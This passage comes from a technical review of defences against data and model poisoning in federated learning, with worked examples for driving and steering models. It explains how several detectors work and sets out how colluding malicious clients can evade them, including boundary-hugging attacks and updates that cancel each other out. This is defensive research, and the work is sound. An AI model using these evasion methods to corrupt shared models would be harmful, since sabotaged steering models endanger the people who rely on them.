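2. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN looks for a dense group that contains more than half of the clients. The server discards everyone outside it.
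3. The server clips the remaining updates to the median length, averages them and adds noise.

FLAME needs an honest majority whose updates point in similar directions. *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) tested it on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, 8 of which had swapped all their labels in pairs. When all clients had similar data, FLAME found every attacker but wrongly excluded 8% of the honest clients. When their data differed moderately, it found only 42% of the attackers and excluded 17% of the honest clients.

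FLAME would probably have difficulty detecting poisoned updates to a steering model late in training. In the earlier example of a car with 20 mislabelled frames, an honest gradient near convergence is mostly random variation. Honest gradients then point in nearly unrelated directions, so they may not form a dense majority that a poisoned gradient would stand out from.

### Consistency over rounds

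FLDetector compares each client with its own past. An honest client's gradient should change from round to round in a way that follows from the change in the global model. Yang and colleagues give the prediction as

$$\hat{g}_i^t = g_i^{t-1} + \hat{H}^t (w_t - w_{t-1})$$

where $\hat{H}^t$ is an estimate of the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change. The server measures the distance $d_i^t$ between the predicted and actual gradients, divides it by the sum of all clients' distances in that round, and averages the result over the last $N$ rounds to get a suspicion score. If a statistical test finds more than one cluster of scores, the server splits the clients into two groups and removes the suspicious one.

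This approach has a blind spot in regression. For a linear model trained on squared error, a client with inputs $X_i$ and $N_i$ labels $y_i$ has the gradient $\frac{2}{N_i} X_i^\top (X_i w - y_i)$. The change between two rounds is

$$g_i^t - g_i^{t-1} = \frac{2}{N_i} X_i^\top X_i\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

The labels no longer appear, so a client that trains on the same falsified labels in every round is exactly as predictable as it would be with correct ones. Its inputs still matter. Because FLDetector uses one Hessian for all clients, an honest car that mostly drives hairpin bends could look more suspicious than a poisoned car on ordinary roads. In a neural network, the labels do affect the Hessian, but only through the model's remaining prediction errors, so the weakness is probably milder but still present.

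FLDetector also needs a recent history for each client, so, like momentum, it suits a few airlines better than a large fleet of cars.

### Outlier limits for each parameter

Global-local inconsistency detection (GLID), by Zhang and colleagues, is unusual because they designed it for a regression task, the prediction of mobile-network traffic. It handles each parameter separately. Let $\theta_{d,i}$ be client $i$'s value for parameter $d$, and let $\bar{\theta}_d$ and $\sigma_d$ be the mean and standard deviation over all $n$ clients. The server computes the limits

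$$\bar{\theta}_d - k\,\sigma_d \quad \text{and} \quad \bar{\theta}_d + k\,\sigma_d, \qquad k = 3$$

and converts each limit $x$ to a percentile, $100\,(P(x) - 0.5)/n$, where $P(x)$ is its position in the sorted list of values. Values outside the limits get a weight of 0. The rest get more weight the closer they are to the mean:

$$\alpha_{d,i} = \frac{\sigma_d}{|\theta_{d,i} - \bar{\theta}_d|}, \qquad \theta_d^{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_{d,i}\,\theta_{d,i}}{\sum_i \alpha_{d,i}}$$

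Unlike the trimmed mean, GLID can remove a different number of values for each parameter. But malicious values also inflate the standard deviation used to detect them. If a share $p$ of the clients all send the same value, that value is at most $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations from the mean, however extreme it is. This maximum is 2 for 20% of clients and 3 for 10%, so a limit of 3 standard deviations never removes the value sent by a colluding group of at least 10%.

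In the earlier example, two of the seven clients send 100. Limits of three standard deviations exclude nobody, and the weighted mean is 14.7 instead of 1.04. If those two clients send 100 and 17.53, the second value exactly equals the unweighted mean, so GLID gives it infinite weight and returns 17.53.

The published tests probably used stricter limits than the formula implies. Under one attack, the default version had almost the same mean absolute error (72.383) as a version that kept only values between the 30th and 70th percentiles (72.382).

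### Reading a classifier's output layer

Label flipping, in which a malicious client gives all examples of one class the label of another, changes only a small part of an update. A classifier has one output neuron per class. If it assigns class $k$ the probability $p_k$, the gradient at that neuron is

$$\delta_k = p_k - y_k$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Suppose the model gives a photograph of a dog a 70% probability of being a dog. With the correct label, the gradient at the "dog" neuron is −0.3. If the attacker labels the photograph "cat", it becomes +0.7, so the malicious and honest clients pull the neuron in opposite directions.

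Jebreel and colleagues measured the effect in a network with 11 million parameters by training one client twice, once on correct labels and once with cats labelled as dogs. The two whole updates were only 0.41 degrees apart and almost equally long. For the "cat" and "dog" neurons alone, however, the gradients from the two runs were 115 degrees apart, and the poisoned gradients were nearly three times as long as the clean ones.

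Their detector, LFighter, uses this contrast. The server picks the two output neurons with the largest gradients, splits the clients into two clusters by those gradients, and removes the cluster that is smaller or more tightly packed. This standard version always produces two clusters, so it removes at least one client even when every client is honest. When each client holds only a single class, LFighter uses HDBSCAN instead.

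In tests by Rahman and colleagues, LFighter caught every attacker on CIFAR-10 when clients had similar data, but only 46% when their data differed moderately. When attackers flipped a quarter of their labels, it caught 17% of the attackers and excluded 14% of the honest clients. A regional attack on steering might alter only 2% of a car's labels, a much smaller share than in that test.

AntiFLipper, Rahman and colleagues' own method, asks each client how well the global model predicts its labels. Each client reports how many examples of each class it has and how many the model gets right. The server pools these counts into an accuracy $\hat{A}_k$ for each class and compares client $j$'s overall accuracy $a_j$ with what its mix of classes would suggest:

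$$r_j = a_j - \sum_k \pi_{jk}\,\hat{A}_k$$

Here $\pi_{jk}$ is the share of class $k$ in the client's data. If the model recognises 90% of cars and 50% of cats, an honest client whose data is 20% cars and 80% cats should report an accuracy of about 58%. A client with false labels will usually report much less. The server also checks whether the client's output-layer update points in an unusual direction. It lowers its trust in suspicious clients over several rounds and excludes them after six warnings.

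When 40% of clients were malicious and clients' data differed moderately, AntiFLipper excluded every attacker and no honest client. Accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 44.2% for plain averaging. When clients' data differed greatly and nobody was malicious, AntiFLipper again excluded no honest client, but a version that used accuracy without correcting for class mix excluded an average of 18.3 of the 20.

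Attackers can also lie about their accuracy by testing the model on the original labels. When the clients' data differed moderately, the output-layer check still caught all of these attackers. When the data differed greatly, AntiFLipper caught 1 of 24 attackers over three runs. In that case, a few clients hold most of the data for each class, so attackers can supply much of the data behind $\hat{A}_k$, and honest clients' output-layer updates vary too much for the output-layer check to work.

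Researchers at KTH in Stockholm have adapted output-layer detection to road-condition classification for driving, in which a model classifies camera images of roads as, for example, smooth or uneven. *Safeguarding Federated Learning-based Road Condition Classification* (Liu, 2025) introduces a detector called FLARE and a measure of harm based on the distance between the true and the false label. This measure is a step towards regression because it counts some errors as worse than others.

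DEFEND, from the same group, uses the size of each output neuron's changes to work out which classes the attacker is targeting. It then separates the clients with a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as overlapping bell-shaped clusters. Each time a client's update looks poisoned, DEFEND lowers that client's rating, until the server excludes it. Exclusion does not undo the harm already done, and Liu and Papadimitratos (2026) argue in *FedTrident* that a defence must also repair the corrupted global model.

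### What a single output neuron reveals

A steering model may have just one output neuron, which computes $\hat{y} = a \cdot h + b$ from the features $h$ that the earlier layers extract from the image. With squared error, residuals $r_i = \hat{y}_i - y_i$ and $N$ frames, its gradients are

$$\nabla_a L = \frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,h_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i = 2\bar{r}$$

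The weight gradient is twice the average of the residual times the features, and the bias gradient is twice the mean residual. Examples from every label range contribute to these same two gradients, so the server has no separate "sharp left" neuron to inspect. Garg and colleagues' path model has more outputs, but each is a coordinate of a point on the path, not a range of steering values.

If the attacker shifts label $i$ by $\delta_i$, the bias gradient changes by $-\frac{2}{N}\sum \delta_i$, so shifts in opposite directions cancel. They need not cancel in the weight gradient, because left and right bends have different features. The server knows $a$, so it can reduce the weight gradient to one number that shows whether errors grow with the steering angle:

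$$a \cdot \nabla_a L = \frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,(\hat{y}_i - b)$$

The table shows both measures for the earlier example of a car with 1,000 frames and a typical error of 3 degrees, assuming that the root-mean-square steering angle is 5 degrees and $b$ is 0. Angles to the left are positive.

| What differs from a typical honest car | Change in bias gradient | Change in $a \cdot \nabla_a L$ |
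|---|---|---|
| Random variation (one standard deviation) | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 20 left-bend frames: 20 degrees recorded as 15 | 0.20 | 4.0 |
| 10 left-bend and 10 right-bend frames: 20 degrees recorded as 15 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 20 straight frames: 0 degrees recorded as −5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Honest car whose sensor reads 8% too low | About 0 | 4.0 |

The bias gradient barely changes under an attack on left bends alone, and it does not reveal one that makes the car understeer in both directions. The second measure puts both attacks about four standard deviations from normal, because sharp bends have large angles. However, it does not detect the attack on straight frames, and it cannot distinguish the attacks on bends from the updates of an honest car with a slightly miscalibrated sensor.

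These are calculations for a single gradient step, and no study has tested such a detector. Training on absolute error would make detection harder because the bias gradient would then be the average sign of the residuals. The attack on 20 left-bend frames would change that average by about 0.018, which is less than its random variation of 0.032. An attacker who alters the update directly can also send an unpoisoned output layer and hide the poison in earlier layers.

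A designer could restore some of the lost information by making the network output a probability for each range of angles. AntiFLipper's reports could also use regions instead of classes, if each car reported its number of frames and mean error for each region. But in the earlier ten-car example, the attacker supplied half of the sharp-bend frames, so the pooled error for that region would be midway between the errors measured against the honest and the false labels. The attacker could also falsify its report.

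### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

*FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) is designed to make subtle differences between updates easier to see. The server divides the range of parameter values into 45 bands and replaces each value with the symbol for its band. It computes the cosine similarity between the resulting symbol sequences and groups the clients by spectral clustering, which treats them as a network with stronger links between similar clients. If it finds more than one group, it splits the clients into two groups and removes the smaller one. A robust aggregation rule then picks the most common value for each parameter, in case some attackers remain.

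The test used 50 clients with handwritten characters from different people. When at least 10% of the clients were malicious, FLAegis classified every client correctly under label flipping, the attack from A Little Is Enough and one other attack. Final accuracy stayed at about 83% under most attacks, compared with 84.5% for plain averaging without an attack.

Two of FLAegis's results are much weaker. When no clients were malicious, it still flagged 18 to 24% of them. Under the Min-Max attack with 10% malicious clients, it classified 73% of clients correctly, but labelling every client honest would have been 90% correct. Excluding honest clients hardly affected accuracy on handwriting, because the remaining clients cover the same characters. It could matter more in a fleet of cars training a steering model, where the excluded cars might be the only ones that drive hairpin bends.

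FLAegis was also weaker when malicious clients copied an unusual honest client. With 40% of clients doing this, accuracy was 81.5% with the robust aggregation rule and 59.2% when plain averaging replaced it, so the detector depended on that rule as a backup.

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does not assume that most clients are honest, but its server must be able to identify at least two that certainly are. A car maker could arrange this by including its own test cars.

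1. PCA reduces all gradients to points in a plane.
2. The distances between known honest clients set a radius, and a density-based algorithm groups points that lie within that radius of one another.
3. The server keeps the group that contains or is nearest to the known honest clients, along with isolated points.
4. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the honest group. They act as bridges to isolated points nearby, so that a second round of clustering can bring back honest clients with unusual data.
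5. The server averages the original gradients of the clients in the final group.

On CIFAR-10 with up to 60% of clients malicious in any round, accuracy was between 80.4% and 81.5% under three attacks, compared with 81.6% without an attack. With Krum, the median or the trimmed mean, accuracy fell below 18%.

The server filters clients in two dimensions but averages their full gradients, which have millions. Zhang and colleagues tested an adaptive attack that exploits this by staying close to honest clients in those two dimensions and deviating in the others. With 60% malicious clients, accuracy was 94.7% with the defence and 73.1% with plain averaging. This is encouraging, but plain averaging kept 95.5% when 10% of clients were malicious, so the attack was weak at more realistic levels. The experiments covered image classification and news recommendation. For steering, the cars known to be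 honest would also have to drive the rare roads, or the server could mistake other honest cars on those roads for attackers.

### Attacks that get past detectors

The Min-Max attack keeps malicious updates no further out than the most extreme honest ones. Yang and colleagues turned the same idea into an optimisation problem and used it against FLAME, FLDetector and centred clipping. Against FLAME and FLDetector, the attacker starts with a backdoored update and moves it towards honest ones until its length or direction falls within the range the detector accepts. An attacker who cannot see other clients' updates estimates that range by training on clean data from the clients it controls.

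The attack succeeded against all three defences, and against FLDetector it needed no knowledge of the server's rule. By contrast, an untargeted attack based on earlier work failed completely against FLAME and FLDetector when Yang and colleagues tested it.

*Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes an untargeted attack. The attacker uses the previous global update to estimate the centre of the accepted region, selects an update near the region's boundary and alters its direction slightly. These small changes add up over many rounds. The tests ran for 2,000 rounds with at least 1,000 clients, a tenth of which took part in each round. The table gives the global model's accuracy under this attack, in per cent.

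| Defence | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 28 | 68 | 10 |
| FoolsGold | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| FLDetector | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Multi-Krum | 86 | 87 | 54 |
| FLAME | 98 | 89 | 82 |

FoolsGold and FLDetector did worse than no defence on the first two datasets, perhaps because they removed or down-weighted honest clients. FLAME largely withstood the newest attack, but an older one that alters only some of the parameters reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 23%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

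All these attacks targeted classifiers, but their principle should carry over to regression. In regression, an attacker can also keep a malicious update within the range of honest updates by choosing a small enough label shift, without solving an optimisation problem.

### Secure aggregation

Most detectors need to see each client's update, but secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server because they can leak information about the training data. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random vector, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each masked update looks like noise to the server, but the vectors cancel in the sum, so the server still gets the correct total.

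FoolsGold, the PCA defence, FLAME, FLDetector, GLID, LFighter, FLAegis and EnCAgg cannot run on only the total of the clients' updates. The server could divide clients into groups and compare the groups' totals, but it could then flag only whole groups, not individual clients. If 10% of clients are malicious and each group has ten members, about 65% of groups contain at least one malicious client.

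Updates can also be compared while encrypted. Rahman and colleagues cite a defence that computes similarities under homomorphic encryption, though this requires more computation. They also suggest a partial solution for AntiFLipper, which they have not built. The server needs only the pooled counts for each class, which secure aggregation could supply, and each client could then compute its own score $r_j$ and send only that number. A malicious client could report a false score, and the check that detects false scores still needs each client's output-layer update.

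## Testing updates on data the server trusts

Most of the detectors above compare clients only with one another, so they can fail when most clients are malicious or when honest clients differ a lot. A server with its own labelled data, called a root dataset, has an independent reference. This dataset is often as small as 100 examples. The server can train on it to see which direction a good update should take, or use it to measure the error of the models that clients send back.

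### FLTrust

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server train in every round as if it were a client.

1. The server trains the current global model on its root dataset, with the same number of steps as the clients, and gets its own update $\Delta_0$.
2. It gives each client a trust score, which is the cosine similarity between the two updates with negative values set to zero:

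$$s_i = \max\left(0, \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_0}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_0\|}\right)$$

3. It rescales each client's update to the length of its own, $\tilde{\Delta}_i = \Delta_i\,\|\Delta_0\|/\|\Delta_i\|$.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust, and applies the result with a learning rate $\alpha$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha\,\frac{\sum_i s_i\,\tilde{\Delta}_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

Suppose a model has two parameters and the server's update, computed from its own data, is (1, 0). Two honest clients send (0.8, 0.6) and (1.6, −1.2). Both score 0.8, and the server halves the second because it is twice as long as the server's update. A malicious client sends (−10, 0) and scores 0. The result is (0.8, 0), whereas a plain average would be (−2.53, −0.2). If the malicious client sends (0.6, 0.8) instead, it scores 0.6, gets 27% of the weight and changes the result to (0.75, 0.22), which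 moves the second parameter even though the server's update leaves it unchanged.

*Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) criticises FLTrust for scaling updates without correcting their direction, and for discarding the whole of any update with a negative score, including any useful part. The paper's own rule corrects the direction, and it beat FLTrust's scoring on two image datasets when malicious clients reversed their updates.

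Cao and colleagues tested each step's contribution on handwritten digits, with 20% of clients malicious. The full method had an error rate of 5 or 6% under five attacks, one of them adaptive. Training only on the server's 100 images gave an error rate of 21%. Keeping negative scores raised the error rate to at least 90% under every attack, and leaving out the rescaling raised it to 94% when attackers sent greatly enlarged updates. Adding the server's own update to the average with full trust raised it to 94% under the adaptive attack.

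FLTrust does not need an honest majority of clients. Across six classification tasks, it withstood adaptive attacks with 40 to 60% malicious clients. It also held up against newer attacks. On two of the datasets used by Mouri and colleagues, it lost 2 to 9 points of accuracy under seven attacks, while the trimmed mean lost up to 43.

The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. It covers any number of malicious clients, but it assumes a strongly convex loss and that the clients' data and the root dataset come from the same distribution. The remaining error is proportional to

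$$\sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{|D_0|}}\,\sqrt{d \ln 6 + \ln(3/\delta)}$$

where $|D_0|$ is the number of root examples, $d$ the number of parameters, $\sigma$ a measure of gradient noise and $\delta$ the probability that the bound fails. With 100 examples and a million parameters this is about $190\,\sigma$, too loose to be informative about a neural network.

### How representative the root dataset must be

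In the main experiments, Cao and colleagues drew the root images at random from the same pool as the clients' data, which is the best case. They then took a growing share of the root images from a single class. The table shows the percentage error rate on CIFAR-10, where an unbiased root dataset has 10% of its images in each class.

| Share from one class | No attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
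| 10% | 18 | 20 |
| 40% | 18 | 27 |
| 60% | 21 | 68 |
| 80% | 90 | 90 |

FLTrust tolerates moderate bias in its root dataset, but when the bias is strong, the model fails even if every client is honest. *FoggyTrust* (2026) adds that when clients' data differ, a single root dataset may not represent them all, which makes the trust scores unreliable.

Two tests from October 2026 disagree about how well FLTrust stops backdoors. *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) used ten clients, sketches in ten classes and a root dataset of 1,000 images. Malicious clients added a small pattern to 20% of their drawings and labelled them "donut". With half of the clients malicious, the backdoor worked on 31% of images under plain averaging and 4% under FLTrust. But FLTrust slowed the attack rather than blocking it. The success rate was still rising when training stopped after 50 rounds, and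 every malicious client had a positive trust score in every round, with an average of 0.16 compared with 0.43 for honest clients. Malicious clients scored higher, 0.29, in a label-flipping test in which most of their data was correct. A car that falsifies only 2% of its labels would probably have a score even closer to an honest car's.

*When Does Trust Help?* (Tusar and Sazid, 2026) studied network intrusion detection with two malicious clients out of ten. The attackers' trigger added a fixed amount to some of the input features. When that amount was 0.5, the backdoor succeeded 23% of the time with FLTrust and 40% without a defence. When it was 2 or more, the backdoor succeeded almost every time, with or without FLTrust. But on another dataset, FLTrust cut the success rate of a strong trigger from nearly 100% to 59%. All of these tests used classifiers, and the results vary too much to safely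 assume any particular level of protection on a new task.

### Rejecting clients by their loss

A server can also use its trusted data as a test set. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019), the paper in which Fang et al. introduced their attacks, proposed loss-function-based rejection (LFR). It adapts the idea behind TRIM, removing clients instead of training examples. If $F$ is the aggregation rule and $L$ the loss on the server's data, the server computes each client's loss impact:

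$$I_i = L\big(w_t + F(\text{all updates})\big) - L\big(w_t + F(\text{all updates except } \Delta_i)\big)$$

A large positive value means the model is better without client $i$. The server removes the $c$ clients with the largest values, where $c$ is the number of malicious clients it is set to tolerate, and aggregates the rest. The method works unchanged for regression, since $L$ can be the squared or absolute error.

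Fang et al. tested LFR on handwritten digits with 100 validation images and 20 malicious clients out of 100. Under an attack designed for the trimmed mean, LFR reduced that rule's error rate from 23% to 12%, the same error rate as without an attack. Under an attack designed for Krum, LFR reduced Krum's error rate only from 72% to 58%, and it raised the trimmed mean's from 15% to 18% because LFR can remove honest clients.

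Garg and colleagues tested LFR on path prediction alongside two related rules. Loss Defence looks at each client separately. It computes $L(w_t + \Delta_i)$, the loss of the client's own model, and removes the clients with the highest values. LossFusion runs both defences and keeps whichever resulting model has the lower loss on the server's data:

$$w_{\text{LF}} = \begin{cases} w_{\text{LFR}} & \text{if } L(w_{\text{LFR}}) < L(w_{\text{LD}}) \\ w_{\text{LD}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

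In the experiments, each defence removed four of the ten clients in every round. Since a round contained one malicious client on average, even a defence that found every attacker also removed about three honest clients. Clients with unusual data are the most likely to be removed, because their models tend to do worse on the server's typical examples.

### How two malicious updates can defeat LFR

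LFR leaves out one client at a time, so it can fail when two malicious updates partly cancel each other out. Garg and colleagues observed that this happened rarely but did great damage.

This example uses the five honest updates from the earlier one, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and adds two malicious updates, 20 and −10. The parameter $w$ starts at 0, and the loss on the server's data is $(w - 1)^2$. The server averages the updates and is set to remove two clients.

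| Client left out | Average of the others | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.17 | 1.37 |
| Malicious, 20 | −0.80 | 3.24 |
| Malicious, −10 | 4.20 | 10.24 |
| Honest, 1.2 | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Honest, 1.1 | 2.35 | 1.82 |
| Honest, 1.0 (either one) | 2.37 | 1.87 |
| Honest, 0.9 | 2.38 | 1.91 |

Leaving out either malicious client makes the model much worse, because nothing then offsets the other one's update. LFR therefore removes the honest clients that sent 1.2 and 1.1. The average of the remaining five updates is 2.58, which is further from 1 than the average with no defence, because the two malicious clients now have two-fifths of the weight instead of two-sevenths.

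The two malicious clients' own models have losses of 361 and 121, while no honest model has a loss above 0.04, so Loss Defence removes the two malicious models and returns 1.04. LossFusion would choose that result.

Loss Defence fails in the opposite case, when a client's own model is accurate but combines badly with the others. Consistently reordering a network's neurons leaves its predictions unchanged, but averaging it with networks in the original order can make the combined model inaccurate. McMahan and colleagues saw a similar effect when they averaged networks trained from different starting points. Garg and colleagues tried an attack of this type that shuffles rows of the weight matrices, and it got past Loss Defence but not LFR. LossFusion covers both weaknesses as long as at least one of the two defences works in a given round.

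### Why average loss misses a regional error

None of these rules can reject an update that leaves the average loss unchanged. Garg and colleagues say this is why loss-based defences did not stop their backdoor, since the poisoned model was accurate whenever the trigger was absent.

A small regional error is nearly as hard to find. Suppose the server holds 200 frames of ordinary driving. About four of them would come from a label region that makes up 2% of driving, with a 9% chance of one or none. In the earlier example of a steering model with an RMSE of 3 degrees, a 5-degree bias in this region raised the MSE from 9 to 9.5. If honest clients' predictions differed from the global model's by a random 1 degree on each frame, their MSEs on the 200 frames would have a standard deviation of about 0.44, nearly as large as the increase of 0.5 caused by the bias.

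The attacker can also introduce the bias gradually. Suppose one round of poisoning moves the predictions in the region by 0.1 degrees. For a frame on which the model is already off by $e$ degrees, the squared error changes by

$$(e + 0.1)^2 - e^2 = 0.2\,e + 0.01$$

The change in loss, summed over four frames, has a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The poisoning therefore has a 49% chance of lowering the loss on those frames, in which case a loss-based rule would count it in the client's favour.

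FLTrust does no better in this example. Suppose that, early in training, all honest gradients share a common part of length 1. The random part has length about 0.19 for a car with 1,000 frames and $2 \times 3/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.42$ for the server, and the poisoning adds a part of length 0.20. If all these parts are perpendicular, an honest car has a trust score of 0.90 and the poisoned car 0.89. Later in training, the common part shrinks towards zero and the direction of the server's gradient becomes mostly noise. Trust scores would then be close to zero, and the server would discard the updates from roughly half of the cars, largely at random. These are estimates for single gradient steps, not experimental results.

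### Checking each label region

The server could instead measure the error in each region separately. The most useful figure is the average signed error, which shows a consistent push in one direction:

$$b_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in \text{region } k} (\hat{y}_i - y_i)$$

With four frames and a typical error of 3 degrees, the standard error of $b_k$ is 1.5 degrees, so the server could detect a 5-degree bias but not a 2-degree one. If the server divided its 200 frames evenly among ten regions, each would have 20 frames and a standard error of about 0.7 degrees. This assumes the frames are independent, and 20 consecutive frames from one bend provide only as much information as far fewer independent ones. A full safety test needs larger samples.

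The server should compare $b_k$ with its value in a model from before the federation began, or with a fixed limit, because a comparison with the previous round would miss a bias that grows by 0.1 degrees each round.

A dataset divided evenly between regions is unsuitable as the root dataset for FLTrust because it overrepresents sharp bends, which biases the server's update. A server that used both FLTrust and a check by region would need two datasets, one that resembles ordinary driving and one with enough frames from every region. Neither Cao and colleagues nor Garg and colleagues tested a check by region.

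A result from Tusar and Sazid suggests that such a check could be worth the effort. Their defence, RepGuard, scores clients by how their models behave on the root dataset, and it left the backdoor with a success rate of 49%. The rate fell to 12% when the server also stamped the attacker's trigger onto its root examples and tested the models on them. Tusar and Sazid treat this only as an upper bound, because in practice the server does not know the trigger. With label regions, however, the server can divide the whole range of steering angles into regions and test every one without knowing which the attacker chose. This advantage disappears if the attacker picks a narrower target, such as sharp left-hand bends in snow, because the number of such combinations grows quickly.

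### Who could supply the data

According to Cao and colleagues, Google has its employees type with its keyboard to create a root dataset for next-word prediction. A car maker could do something similar with test drivers and calibrated sensors, sending the drivers to mountain roads to fill rare regions of the data. Perifanis and Pavlidis point to data that many operators already have from training a first version of their model centrally, before federated training starts. Keeping some of that data costs less than collecting more, but it is less useful if roads, cameras or cars have changed since.

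Privacy rules prevent some servers from obtaining trusted data. *FL-OA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore assigns the testing to a third party that already holds suitable data. The server forwards the clients' updates to this auditor, which trains its own reference update, compares each client's update with it on only the parameters the auditor judges most important, and returns a score for each client. The server never has access to the auditor's data, but the auditor has access to every client's update and must be trusted to score them honestly. For driving, the auditor might be a vehicle-testing organisation.

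Whoever supplies the root dataset becomes a target. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if an insider poisons the root dataset or if its data come from the internet. If one person mislabelled the four sharp-bend frames in a set of 200, the server would have no correct reference for sharp bends.

### Testing behaviour instead of parameters

RepGuard compares each client's model with one the server has trained itself by running the root examples through both. It combines the similarity of the models' internal features, the similarity of their outputs, and the client model's accuracy. When clients' data differed severely, the backdoor succeeded 48% of the time under RepGuard and 86% under FLTrust, although strong triggers still defeated RepGuard.

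*Poster: FedWM-Guard* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) applies the idea to cars that use a world model, which predicts how the surrounding scene will develop under each action the car might take. A planner picks an action based on these predictions. A malicious client could leave the predictions for the next moment accurate and corrupt only those several steps ahead, for instance by making an obstacle disappear from the predicted scene, and ordinary validation loss might not change. The proposed defence has four parts.

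1. The server checks signatures, limits the size of updates and caps each client's weight.
2. It applies each client's update to the global model separately and runs the resulting model on hidden test scenarios, called canaries. It records the short-term error, the deviation of long-term predictions from a trusted reference, violations of safety margins, and disagreement within an ensemble of models. A weighted sum of the four gives a suspicion score $V_i$.
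3. After deployment, each car compares earlier predictions with what its sensors later recorded.
4. If the mismatch persists, a simpler controller that does not use the world model restricts what the planner may do.

Clients whose suspicion score exceeds a threshold are out. The others get a weight proportional to

$$\max\big(0, \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_{\text{root}})\big)\,e^{-V_i/T}$$

which multiplies FLTrust's trust score by a penalty for suspicious predictions. With $T = 1$, a client with $V_i = 3$ gets about 14% of the weight of one with $V_i = 1$ and the same cosine. The server also runs the combined model on the canaries before accepting it, to catch groups of clients whose updates look harmless one by one. When several cars in an area report a persistent mismatch, the server verifies it and adds a similar scenario to the canaries.

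The poster describes planned experiments in the Carla simulator but reports no results. Liu and Papadimitratos leave open how to avoid rejecting updates from honest cars that meet rare, dangerous situations, and how to test each update while using secure aggregation. The comparison with later sensor data covers only the action the car took, so a false prediction about an action it rejected can go unnoticed. Like a root dataset, the canaries can reveal an attack only on situations they include.

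Pan and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, keep the test inputs secret for another reason. An attacker who knows a fixed detection measure can train the malicious model to score well on it. In their system, which has no central server, some clients feed private random inputs, or probes, into their neighbours' models. These clients look for unusual reactions by measuring how uncertain the outputs are, how much they change when noise is added to the input, and whether a few internal activations are extreme. A learning algorithm then decides which neighbours to rely on. Pan and Tang report results competitive with the best existing defences against backdoors.

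The probes need no trusted labels, but the method would need changes for steering. Pan and Tang define it for models that assign a probability to each class, whereas a steering network outputs only an angle. The server could instead measure how much the angle changes under noise. Regional poisoning would probably remain hard to detect, because a model that steers 5 degrees too little on sharp bends may react to random inputs just as a clean one does.

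### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

The server can also inspect the global model after training. For classifiers, the usual method searches, class by class, for a small change to the input that makes the model choose that class for every image. A regression model has no classes to try. A second obstacle, according to *Defending Deep Regression Models Against Backdoor Attacks* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2024), is that every neuron in a regression model's last hidden layer contributes to the output, whereas in a backdoored classifier a few neurons often control the attack.

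Their method, DRMGuard, searches for a trigger without guessing the target. It assumes that a backdoored model gives nearly the same output for every image that contains the trigger. A small generative network alters each clean image, and training adjusts this network to minimise

$$\lambda_1 V + D + \lambda_2 R$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the model's output across the altered images (averaged over the outputs if there are several), $D$ is the average size of the alterations, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. A low $V$ means that different images lead to nearly the same output. The term $R$ uses a pattern that Du and colleagues found in backdoored models, where the angle between an image's internal features and the weights of the output layer varied much less between triggered images than between clean ones. $R$, the ratio of the two variances, was between 0.0002 and 0.08 for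 four attacks on models that estimate gaze direction or head pose.

DRMGuard needs the trained model and a small set of clean, correctly labelled images, both of which a federated server with a root dataset would have. Du and colleagues report that it clearly outperformed four defences adapted from classification. However, it looks for backdoors that produce a fixed output, and an attacker can instead shift the output relative to the correct one. The backdoor by Garg and colleagues bends the end of the correct path for each road, so its outputs still vary from image to image and DRMGuard might miss it. DRMGuard also can't find a trigger in regional poisoning, because that attack doesn't use one.

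SafeTime, a defence for models that forecast several time series at once, looks for the backdoor in the training data instead. *The Target Betrays the Trigger* (Obioma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a model trained on squared error learns the average of its labels. If $\Delta$ is the change the attacker makes to the values that follow a trigger, the forecast shifts by exactly the average of $\Delta$ for that input. The attacker can vary individual labels, but the backdoor exists only if their average is still wrong. The same is true of falsified steering angles in a label region.

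SafeTime looks for unusual movements that recur within one series or appear in several at once, and compares them with movements at the same time of day on other days. It then replaces the values of suspicious series with estimates from the others and trains the model on the result. Obioma and colleagues tested it on five datasets and six model types against four attacks. The trigger raised the attack's success rate by as much as 0.998 without SafeTime and by at most 0.096 with it. SafeTime also found 351 of the 352 series poisoned by an adaptive attacker who could run the whole defence in advance.

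SafeTime needs no clean data, but it assumes that the attacker has poisoned only a minority of the series and that the remaining series predict the poisoned ones well. It also needs the raw data, which a federated server does not have. A malicious client would not run SafeTime, but an honest one could use it to clean data that an outsider had poisoned, such as readings from many roadside sensors.

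## When honest clients differ from one another

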